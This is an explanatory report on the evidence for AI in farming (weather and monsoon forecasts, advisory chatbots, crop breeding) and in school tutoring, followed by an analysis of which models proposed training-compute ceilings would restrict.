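AI could help farmers grow more food by forecasting the weather, giving advice and speeding up the breeding of better crops. Specialised weather models have reached the most people so far. About 38 million Indian farmers received forecasts based on them in 2025. Researchers have measured how farmers respond to forecasts, but there is little evidence yet that AI has raised harvests or incomes. Much of the world's hunger comes from poverty and war, which better predictions do little to change.

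### How an AI weather model works

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and water move between them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best. Each step of its high-resolution model covers about seven and a half minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps on a supercomputer.

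AI weather models learn from records of past weather. Most use ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines past observations with a physics model, and train on the years since 1979. The neural network receives the weather at one moment and predicts it a few hours later, often six. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its predictions and the archive. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the network makes 40 predictions, using each as the starting point for the next. The forecast gives temperature, wind, pressure, humidity and often rain at up to a million points on the globe.

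Forty passes through a neural network need far less computing than 1,920 steps of a physics model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. ECMWF reports that its own AI system is over 10 times faster than its physics model and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Some of that saving comes from the AI system's coarser grid. According to meteo.be, the website of Belgium's weather service, the AI system's grid points are 31 kilometres apart and the physics model's are 9, so the physics model has about 12 times as many points to calculate.

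The AI weather models still depend on physics-based modeling. A physics model helped create their training data, and most of them, including ECMWF's, start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the current weather.

### Accuracy and record-breaking weather

Since July 2025, ECMWF has run an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts, 51 in this case. If 10 of the 51 show rain, the chance of rain is about 20%. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the AI ensemble is up to 25% more accurate than the physics ensemble, though it is worse at predicting conditions high in the atmosphere.

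Average accuracy can hide failures in forecasting rare weather, which often does the most damage to crops. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, HRES. The comparison covered cases in 2020 when heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979, including more than 160,000 heat records. HRES was more accurate on these records at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further the weather went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it.

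Part of the explanation is how these models train. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. A model that trains to minimise average squared error will predict 39, so it will never forecast a record even though it has learned the odds correctly. HRES simulates one possible future and would sometimes show 42.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) qualifies Zhang's earlier result by also counting the records that each model predicted but that never happened. The table uses the study's error rates to show what each model would forecast if 100 heat records occurred.

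| Per 100 actual heat records | HRES (physics) | GraphCast (AI) | Aurora (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records forecast | 152 | 60 | 38 |
| Correct forecasts | 53 | 30 | 27 |
| False alarms | 99 | 30 | 11 |
| Missed records | 47 | 70 | 73 |

HRES correctly predicts more weather records because it forecasts far more of them, and about two-thirds of those forecasts are wrong. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital preparing for a heatwave may prefer false alarms to missed heatwaves, while a farmer who sells cattle because of a false alarm loses money.

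AI ensembles avoid much of the problem because they give a range of possible temperatures instead of a single average. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than those of ECMWF's physics ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share of such misses to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than the AI ensembles'.

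*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for four AI ensembles on record heat and cold, but a smaller one on extreme wind. Both studies cover only 2022, and neither tests rain, which matters most to many farmers. Rain is also harder to predict. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that errors in its ensemble forecasts of surface temperature and wind fell by 10%, while its rain forecasts improved by only 0.5% to 1%.

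More intelligence would probably improve weather forecasting less than it would improve the choice of drug targets. Small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless, and meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. Specialised models already give useful forecasts for much of that period. A superintelligence might find better methods, but it would also need better measurements.

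### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Many Indian farmers depend on the monsoon, a rainy season of about four months. If they sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. They need to know when continuous rain will begin in their area, preferably several weeks ahead. Public forecasts, however, gave them either a single date for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south, or a few days' notice.

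Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics model on this task. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in central India, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those from always predicting the historical average date. No model was consistently best, and the physics model was among the few that remained useful up to about three weeks ahead. AI's main advantage was that researchers could use little computing power to rerun the same models on decades of past weather and check them.

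The team chose two specialised systems, ECMWF's AI model and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physics model with neural networks. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the researchers turned the output into a forecast that farmers could use. One of the researchers was Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring theory.

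A forecast of when the rains will begin is worth sending to farmers only if it is better than what they can already work out for themselves. In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no steady rain by that date can rule out all the years in which it came earlier. The rains are that late in about 21.4% of years, so the chance that they will begin that week rises to 42% (9 divided by 21.4).

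The AI models alone did not meet that standard more than a week ahead. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined them with the updated historical odds in a statistical model, which gave the AI more weight where it had been reliable. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast had a Brier score about 15% better than the updated odds one week ahead. The advantage shrank after that but lasted four weeks. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because the AI models had trained on many of the same years.

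India's Ministry of Agriculture sent the forecasts by text message every week in 2025. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) describes how the nonprofit designed the messages and tested them with farmers before they went out in 13 states. In an unusual season, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier score was about 20% better than the historical odds.

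Each forecast covered an area roughly 200 kilometres across. In 7 of the programme's 28 areas, the rains that matter for planting began before any message went out.

In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) launched a successor. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that the new system combines AI with conventional models and issues weekly forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts). The government gives its error as four days, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how far off the historical average would have been in the same places.

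The 2026 season also showed that monsoon forecasts remain uncertain. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that on 15 May the IMD predicted the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, but it came late. The error was in the department's traditional national forecast, so it doesn't show how accurate the new block-level system is.

Other countries may gain more than India. Masiwal and colleagues note that forecasts for tomorrow in some poor countries have been less accurate than forecasts for next week in rich ones. The SciDev.Net news article *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports plans to use the Indian approach in 30 countries within two years, with software that can run on a laptop. Those countries will still need rain gauges to check the forecasts and a way to get them to farmers.

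### What farmers do with a forecast

Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) claims that the forecasts helped farmers adjust their planting. The 38 million figure counts people who were sent messages. In a telephone survey by the agriculture ministry's call centres in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting in response. The survey had no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year anyway.

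Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of a different forecast. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, insurance or neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses a statistical method based on early signs of the monsoon in temperature and humidity. It did not use an AI weather model, so the results show what a good early forecast can do, whatever method produces it.

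Farmers in the forecast villages received the forecast at least a month before the season, according to Down To Earth's *Study looks into farmers’ behaviour based on forecast information*. Those who learned that the rains would come earlier than they had expected planted more land and spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser, and Burlig and colleagues report higher farm profits among some of them. The first version of the paper, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, reports that farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected substantially reduced the land they planted and some of their spending.

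A forecast can therefore help farmers without increasing the food supply. A family that expects a poor season and plants less saves money it would have lost, but it also grows less. Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions, because profits in a single season depend too much on luck. Their argument holds if farmers understand the forecast and its probabilities are right, but changes in decisions don't measure how large the benefit is. The Telangana results also may not hold for the 2025 programme, because its messages reached far more people and often arrived closer to the rains.

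### Advice by chatbot

Government advisers rarely or never visit most small farmers. General assistants can answer questions in local languages at any hour, and several organisations have adapted them for farming. Singh and colleagues (2024) describe Farmer.Chat, an assistant from the nonprofit Digital Green that had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in four countries. India's government says its chatbot Kisan e-Mitra answers about 20,000 questions a day, many of them about farm payments. These usage figures don't show whether farmers harvested or earned more.

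The best available estimate comes from simpler services that send farmers advice by mobile phone, mostly as texts or recorded messages. In 2019, Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach combined trials of these services in India and sub-Saharan Africa and found that yields rose by about 4% on average. A farmer who harvests two tonnes of maize would gain 80 kilograms, worth around $20 at $250 a tonne. That is a good return on a service that costs a dollar or two per farmer, but it won't lift a family out of poverty. Chatbots might do better because they can respond to a farmer's particular problem, but they might do worse because they can give a wrong dose of pesticide, and a farmer may leave out an important detail, as many people did when they asked AI about medical symptoms in the Oxford study.

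Specialised systems can help with some diagnoses. PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app, recognises diseases in photographs of cassava, a staple crop in much of Africa. In a 2020 study by Mrisho and colleagues, it identified symptoms correctly in 65% of cases, compared with 40% to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. But cassava's viral diseases can't be cured. The farmer has to pull up infected plants and replace them with healthy cuttings, so the diagnosis is useful only where farmers can get them.

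### Breeding better crops

Plant breeders cross promising parents, grow the offspring and select the best as parents of the next generation. A standard equation gives the expected improvement per year:

gain = i × r × σ / L

i measures how strictly breeders select, r is how accurately they identify the best plants, σ is the genetic variation among the plants, and L is the number of years per generation. Field trials increase r, but they also increase L.

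In genomic selection, breeders train a model on plants whose DNA and yields they have already measured. The model then predicts the yield of new seedlings from their DNA, so breeders can choose parents without waiting for a harvest. If accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.4 but a generation takes 1.5 years instead of 5, accuracy divided by generation length rises from 0.14 to 0.27, and yields improve almost twice as fast. After a few generations, the plants differ so much from those in the training data that the predictions become unreliable, and breeders need new field trials.

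In one of the better field tests, reported in 2015, Beyene and colleagues used genomic selection on eight groups of tropical maize. Under drought, the resulting hybrids yielded 7.3% more than conventionally bred hybrids. Genomic selection has most clearly saved time in cattle breeding. After American dairy breeders adopted it, the typical age of the fathers of new breeding bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half.

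Most of these programmes used fairly simple statistical models that only loosely count as AI. A 2021 review by Montesinos-López and colleagues found that deep learning did not clearly predict better than the older methods, partly because breeders have too little data to train large networks. This may change as they collect more, for example with cameras on drones. A more capable general model could also suggest which genes to edit, but the edited plants would have to grow through several seasons in different places before anyone could trust them. Companies would then have to multiply the seed and persuade farmers to buy it. Many African farmers still grow varieties that are more than ten years old.

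### Why people go hungry

According to the United Nations, about 673 million people were undernourished in 2024, and 2.6 billion could not afford a healthy diet. Yet the world's farms supply close to 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, more than most people need. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that famines often happen because some people lose the means to buy food, even when there is enough. His best-known example was the Bengal famine of 1943, when wartime inflation raised the price of rice far beyond what rural labourers could afford. Historians dispute how short food was in Bengal, but few reject his general point. Higher yields can still help the poor by lowering food prices or raising the incomes of those who farm.

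Farmers often understand the problem of storage perfectly well. In Kenya, maize prices rise by 25% to 40% or more between the harvest and the lean season, but many farmers still sell at harvest because they need cash for school fees or debts. In a randomised trial by Burke, Bergquist and Miguel (2019), farmers offered loans at harvest stored more maize, sold it later and earned more. The farmers lacked credit, which a better price forecast would not have provided.

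Governments can also make shortages worse. In July 2023, India banned exports of most white rice to hold down prices at home, partly because of worries about the monsoon, and world rice prices rose to their highest level in about 15 years. More accurate warnings of bad harvests could help importing countries buy early, but they could also lead exporters to ban exports sooner.

The *Global Report on Food Crises* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much prediction could help in the worst cases. It counted 295 million people facing acute hunger in 53 countries and territories in 2024. The main cause was conflict for about 140 million of them, extreme weather for 96 million and economic shocks for 59 million. Weather forecasts could therefore directly address the main cause for at most a third of these people. Even that overestimates the benefit, because farmers warned of a drought still need water.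 *43% Less Rain* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that India's rainfall was running 43% below normal in June 2026, and Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level* reports that only about 55% of the country's farmland has irrigation.

Forecasts help hungry people most when money comes with them. In July 2020, a flood forecast led the World Food Programme to send about $53 each to thousands of poor households in Bangladesh before the water peaked. Pople and colleagues found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. The forecast came from a conventional flood model, and the scheme worked because donors had agreed in advance to pay when the model predicted a severe flood.

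## Education

AI tutors can raise test scores, but the gains in ordinary schools have mostly been modest. One of the best results comes from software with no language model. In the largest and longest school trial of an AI tutor so far, most pupils rarely asked it for help, even after a mistake. Pupils' effort may therefore limit what they learn from AI more than the tutor's intelligence does.

### What a tutor does

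Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A good tutor sees that she has added the numerators and denominators separately, asks how the answer can be smaller than 1/2, and gives her time to work it out. The tutor should then choose an exercise she can solve with some effort, and has to keep her working when she would rather stop.

Older teaching software marks answers and picks exercises of suitable difficulty, but it can only show hints that someone wrote in advance. A language model can respond to the pupil's own words. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 people, in which learning gains with ChatGPT's hints were statistically indistinguishable from those with human tutors' hints.

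Human tutors remain the standard of comparison for AI tutors. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average gain from tutoring programmes at about 0.3 standard deviations, one of the largest for any change in schooling. Intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year, so few schools can offer them widely.

### Gains in standard deviations

Researchers express such gains as an effect size, the d in the earlier formula for the size of drug trials. For a school programme, it is the difference between the average scores with and without the programme, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the average is 65 with the programme and 60 without, the effect size is 5/20, or 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

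Many studies also convert effect sizes into years of schooling, which is much less reliable. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pupils learn 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year in one international benchmark and 0.20 to 0.30 in stronger school systems. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations could therefore equal anywhere from 10 to 20 months of school.

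### After-school programmes in India and Nigeria

Mindspark is a specialised system that tests what a pupil knows and sets exercises at that level, which may be several years below the pupil's grade. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial that used a lottery to give some pupils free places at Mindspark's after-school centres. The trial covered 619 pupils in Delhi, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi than pupils who lost. Weak pupils gained about as much as strong ones, while weak pupils who lost the lottery learned almost nothing at school over the same period.

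In Nigeria, the World Bank tested Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant running on GPT-4, in after-school sessions led by teachers. About 800 secondary pupils in Edo State took part in mid-2024 (Vota, 2025). *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that six weeks of sessions raised scores on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI by 0.31 standard deviations, and scores in English alone by 0.23. The paper equates the programme's benefit with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which matches the 0.31 gain if pupils normally gain 0.15 to 0.21 a year. At that rate, the gain in English would equal 1.1 to 1.5 years.

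Both programmes gave pupils extra lessons with an adult in the room, while the comparison groups received none. Mindspark's centres combined about 45 minutes of software with 45 minutes of teaching in small groups. Neither trial can therefore show how much pupils would have learned from the software alone.

### Hints or answers

A chatbot that gives answers can make practice easier without teaching much. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The experiment ran for four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the full solution. The rest used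 textbooks and notes. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

The table compares each AI group with the pupils who had only textbooks and notes, using the figures in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (unrestricted) | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints only) | 127% more | About the same |

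GPT Tutor, which was limited to hints, taught better than the unrestricted GPT Base, but no better than a textbook. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. But teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem. Without that help, GPT-4 solved these problems correctly only about half the time. The experiment therefore can't show how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from withholding answers and how much came from having correct ones. Today's models would make far fewer errors on school maths, but that would also make copying from them more rewarding.

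Both versions ran on the same model, so the experiment supports limiting a tutor's behavior, not its capability. Behavioral limits work only where a school controls the software, because a pupil who gets hints in class can still ask an unrestricted chatbot for the answer at home. FutureEd notes that Anthropic has found many college students apparently using Claude to get answers.

### Two years in Tennessee

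Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. It is a general assistant adapted for teaching and is used alongside Khan Academy's ordinary exercises. Oreopoulos and Low tested the two together in 18 Tennessee middle schools from 2024 to 2026. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use both in existing remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, other practice software.

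Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and 0.08 in the second year. These averages include many pupils who had already left the remedial sessions. The estimated gain for a pupil who stayed throughout the second year is 0.14. Using the standard deviation of the comparison pupils, whose scores varied less than those of all pupils in the schools, raises the second-year average from 0.08 to 0.12. Effect sizes from different trials may therefore not be directly comparable.

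The gain per hour was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or remarks such as "idk". Pupils who mastered more skills improved more. Once Oreopoulos and Low took mastery into account, pupils who chatted more did not improve more.

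In January 2026, Khan Academy tried to increase use of its AI tutor, Khanmigo, by having it open shortly after an exercise page loaded, but pupils wrote to it no more often than before. In a smaller experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues required some pupils to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. AI help improved their answers to the next question, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

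The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the tutor could still have had a small benefit. Results from the state's maths test are also still to come.

### Lessons built around AI

Pupils used AI much more when teachers organised the lesson around it. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and the education organisation Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's general assistant Gemini in its Guided Learning mode for two of their four weekly lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

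After eight weeks, scores in the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations higher than in the comparison classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils had no extra lesson time, and an independent organisation wrote and ran the tests, so the trial avoids two weaknesses of the others. But the comparison classes had neither Gemini nor the devices, so some of the benefit may have come from working in pairs or from the novelty of a tablet. The AEA RCT Registry lists complete records for only 1,423 pupils.

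Stronger pupils gained more. The reported relationship implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. A pupil who reads poorly has trouble learning from a text conversation, however good the explanations are.

Chung and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they changed the order of the exercises instead of the chatbot. Their trial followed 770 pupils at ten high schools in Taipei through a five-month Python programming course. All the pupils used the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers to those who had made little effort. Half the pupils received a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard, while a specialised algorithm chose the problems for the rest.

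The algorithm keeps many possible profiles of each pupil, with different starting levels, learning speeds and limits. After each problem, a language model assesses the pupil's attempts and conversation with the chatbot, and the algorithm gives more weight to the profiles that fit this assessment. It then simulates possible sequences of future problems, picks the one that should teach the pupil the most, and sets its first problem.

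Pupils who received problems in the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. They completed about as many problems as the others but spent more time on them. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while pupils with some experience gained almost nothing. The Hechinger Report points out that all the pupils were volunteers who could earn a certificate for their college applications. Pupils in compulsory remedial lessons may be harder to motivate.

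### AI compared with human tutors

AI can also advise human tutors. Stanford researchers developed Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what an online tutor might say next. The trial in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the least experienced tutors benefited most. In an early pilot, the suggestions took more than 30 seconds to appear, which frustrated tutors in the middle of a conversation.

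*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils in which Google's LearnLM, a general model with extra training for teaching, wrote messages and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no changes, but the trial does not show how pupils would have done without their review.

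*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors more directly. It measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. AI tutoring was statistically equivalent to expert human tutoring, and one AI tutor matched the human tutors at less than a nine-hundredth of the cost per percentage point gained. These results may not apply to struggling 12-year-olds, who, unlike candidates for graduate school who volunteer for a study, have not learned how to study or agreed to be tutored.

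### Teachers and equipment

AI can save teachers time. In a 2024 trial by England's Education Endowment Foundation, science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time planning lessons. But Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, found that pupils' interest and enjoyment fell by 0.11 standard deviations when their teachers received a general AI tool. Their study, which has not yet been peer reviewed, covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at Turkish private schools in spring 2025. FutureEd reports lower exam scores among pupils of weaker teachers, and quotes Sungu's view that teachers let AI produce their materials with very little input.

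Many schools lack the equipment to use AI. UNESCO reported in 2023 that only about 40% of primary schools worldwide had internet access. Simpler technology can avoid part of the problem. Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp, raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations in a trial at 11 schools in Ghana. However, supplying devices does little by itself. When Peru gave laptops to pupils in hundreds of rural schools, researchers found no improvement in maths or language.

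### Whether short trials predict lasting learning

Most experiments on AI tutoring are short. Chung and colleagues examined 44 studies of ChatGPT's effect on learning and found that 31 had lasted eight weeks or less. The typical study had only about 36 people in each group. With groups that small, and without adjustment for earlier scores, the standard error of an effect size is about

√(2/36) = 0.24

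so a result usually has to exceed 0.46 to count as statistically significant. If researchers publish mainly significant results, small studies will make AI tutors look far better than they are.

A test right after a lesson can also measure learning that pupils will soon forget. In a physics course at Harvard, students using an AI tutor learned about twice as much as those in a well-designed class, but they were tested immediately afterwards. Pupils' enthusiasm may fade as well. In the second year of the Tennessee trial, pupils who were new to the programme gained 0.22 standard deviations, while those in their second year gained 0.09, although this comparison rests on a small, selected group.

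Short trials can also miss benefits that take time to appear. *AI in education 7 five things I learned*, by the British maths platform Eedi, reports that its software had no measurable effect in the first year of a trial but a clear one after two. A second trial found a smaller effect that could be due to chance. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial Eedi has since planned with 1,200 pupils to compare supervised AI with human tutors on a standardised test.

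### Costs

Khanmigo costs about $15 per pupil per year because the Tennessee schools already had staff for the sessions. The table compares this with the costs of other programmes. The figure for American tutoring is an illustrative one within the usual range, and those for Mindspark and the phone lessons are approximate.

| Programme | Gain (standard deviations) | Cost per pupil | Cost per 0.1 gained |
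|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | 0.06 in a year | $15 | $25 |
| Mindspark centres | 0.37 in 4.5 months | $68 | $18 |
| Phone lessons from human instructors | About 0.33 in 8 weeks | $12 | $4 |
| Intensive human tutoring in the US | 0.3 in a year | $3,000 | $1,000 |

In 2023, Angrist and colleagues reported trials of phone lessons in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Instructors called primary school children for about 20 minutes a week to practise arithmetic, and the tests covered only basic skills. The lessons were cheap partly because wages in these countries are low, and an American school could not get the same gain at that price.

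AI tutoring is thus better value than human tutoring in rich countries, but not necessarily in poor ones. Grouping children by what they know can achieve a lot without technology. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, about 50 days of camps that grouped children this way raised reading and maths scores by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Mindspark uses the same idea. In Tennessee, the cheapest option may be to leave out the AI, since Khan Academy's exercises are free and pupils appear to learn about as much from them.

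### Whether a more capable tutor would teach more

In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with individual tutors scored two standard deviations higher than pupils in ordinary classes. His experiments lasted a few weeks, and later tutoring programmes have raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, though his figure still inspires hopes for AI tutors. Human tutors already have general intelligence, can see a pupil's face and can insist that she finish the exercise. A superhuman tutor might do better, but the average human result gives little reason to expect a gain close to Bloom's.

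Evidence on whether better models teach better is mixed. *StudentBench* found clear differences between AI tutors, including how well they planned lessons and held a conversation. But *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical review of many studies, found no significant difference between results with ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for both. The studies it compared also differed in many other ways, so the review could easily have missed a modest advantage.

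In Tennessee, pupils wrote to the AI tutor Khanmigo in about one in six of the sessions in which they made a mistake. A tutor that explained better would still have affected only those sessions, unless its explanations also led pupils to ask more often. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that pupils might ask more often if the tutor could speak, watch them work or remember earlier lessons. But using software more does not guarantee learning. On an American reading platform, encouragement from human tutors led pupils to use the software more but did not raise their scores.

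For most school subjects, pupils' effort and the way schools organise lessons probably limit learning more than the intelligence of today's models does. More capable AI could help most where no suitable teacher is available, such as for advanced physics in a small rural school or lessons in a language that current models handle badly. An autonomous agent could also track a pupil's progress for years and detect when she was falling behind, but none of these trials tested one.

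## What capability restrictions would cut off

Governments could cap the computing power used to train a model, favour specialised systems over general ones, require people to direct what AI does, or limit who may use it. Most of the specialised systems that read scans, forecast the weather or control buildings would remain available under all of these restrictions. General assistants and autonomous agents would be restricted more, but how much depends partly on whether existing models may keep running.

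### Ceilings on training compute

Supporters of restrictions often want to limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because regulators can count these operations but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Another reason is that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. However, compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

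Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. He counts all the computation behind a model's output, so the total for a small model trained on a larger model's answers includes the larger model's total. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, wants a ceiling a thousand times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs would need none. Existing models could keep running, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

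The table compares some well-known models with both proposals. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens it learns from (pieces of text or biological sequence), then by six. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimates for AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, are based on the number of chips and the training time.

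| Model | Kind | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | New run of this size under MIRI's draft treaty | Under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Specialised | 3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | Allowed |
| GraphCast | Specialised | 10²² | Close to the approval threshold | Allowed |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | Specialised | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Just over the ceiling, so banned unless exempt | Allowed |
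| Evo 2 | Specialised | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned unless exempt | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI | General | 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Allowed |
| GPT-4 | General | 2 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Allowed, with reporting |
| Grok 3, from xAI | General | More than 10²⁶ | Banned | Allowed, with reporting |

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) attributes the ESM3 figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The rule of thumb gives only 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model of that size trained on 771 billion tokens, but 4.5 × 10²³ for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The published figure therefore probably belongs to the largest version. Epoch AI considers its confident compute estimates accurate within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones within a factor of 30, so GraphCast and ESM3 are too close to the treaty's thresholds for anyone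 to be certain which side they fall on.

Aguirre writes that AlphaFold used 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute. By the estimates in the table, the fraction is closer to 1/7,000, but AlphaFold is still far below his ceiling.

When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, no model had reached his ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, so it would not have blocked any model that doctors, farmers or teachers were using. The ceiling may now be close to taking effect. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, as they did for more than a decade, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP by the second half of 2026. Epoch AI also projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The ceiling would mainly affect the next generations of general models.

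The MIRI treaty would stop much more, though less than you might expect from its low limit on training compute. A clinic could keep its general assistant and even adapt it. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of medical notes takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the level that needs approval. But the clinic would not get a much stronger assistant later. The economist Michael Webb, whom Aguirre quotes, thinks even models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth.

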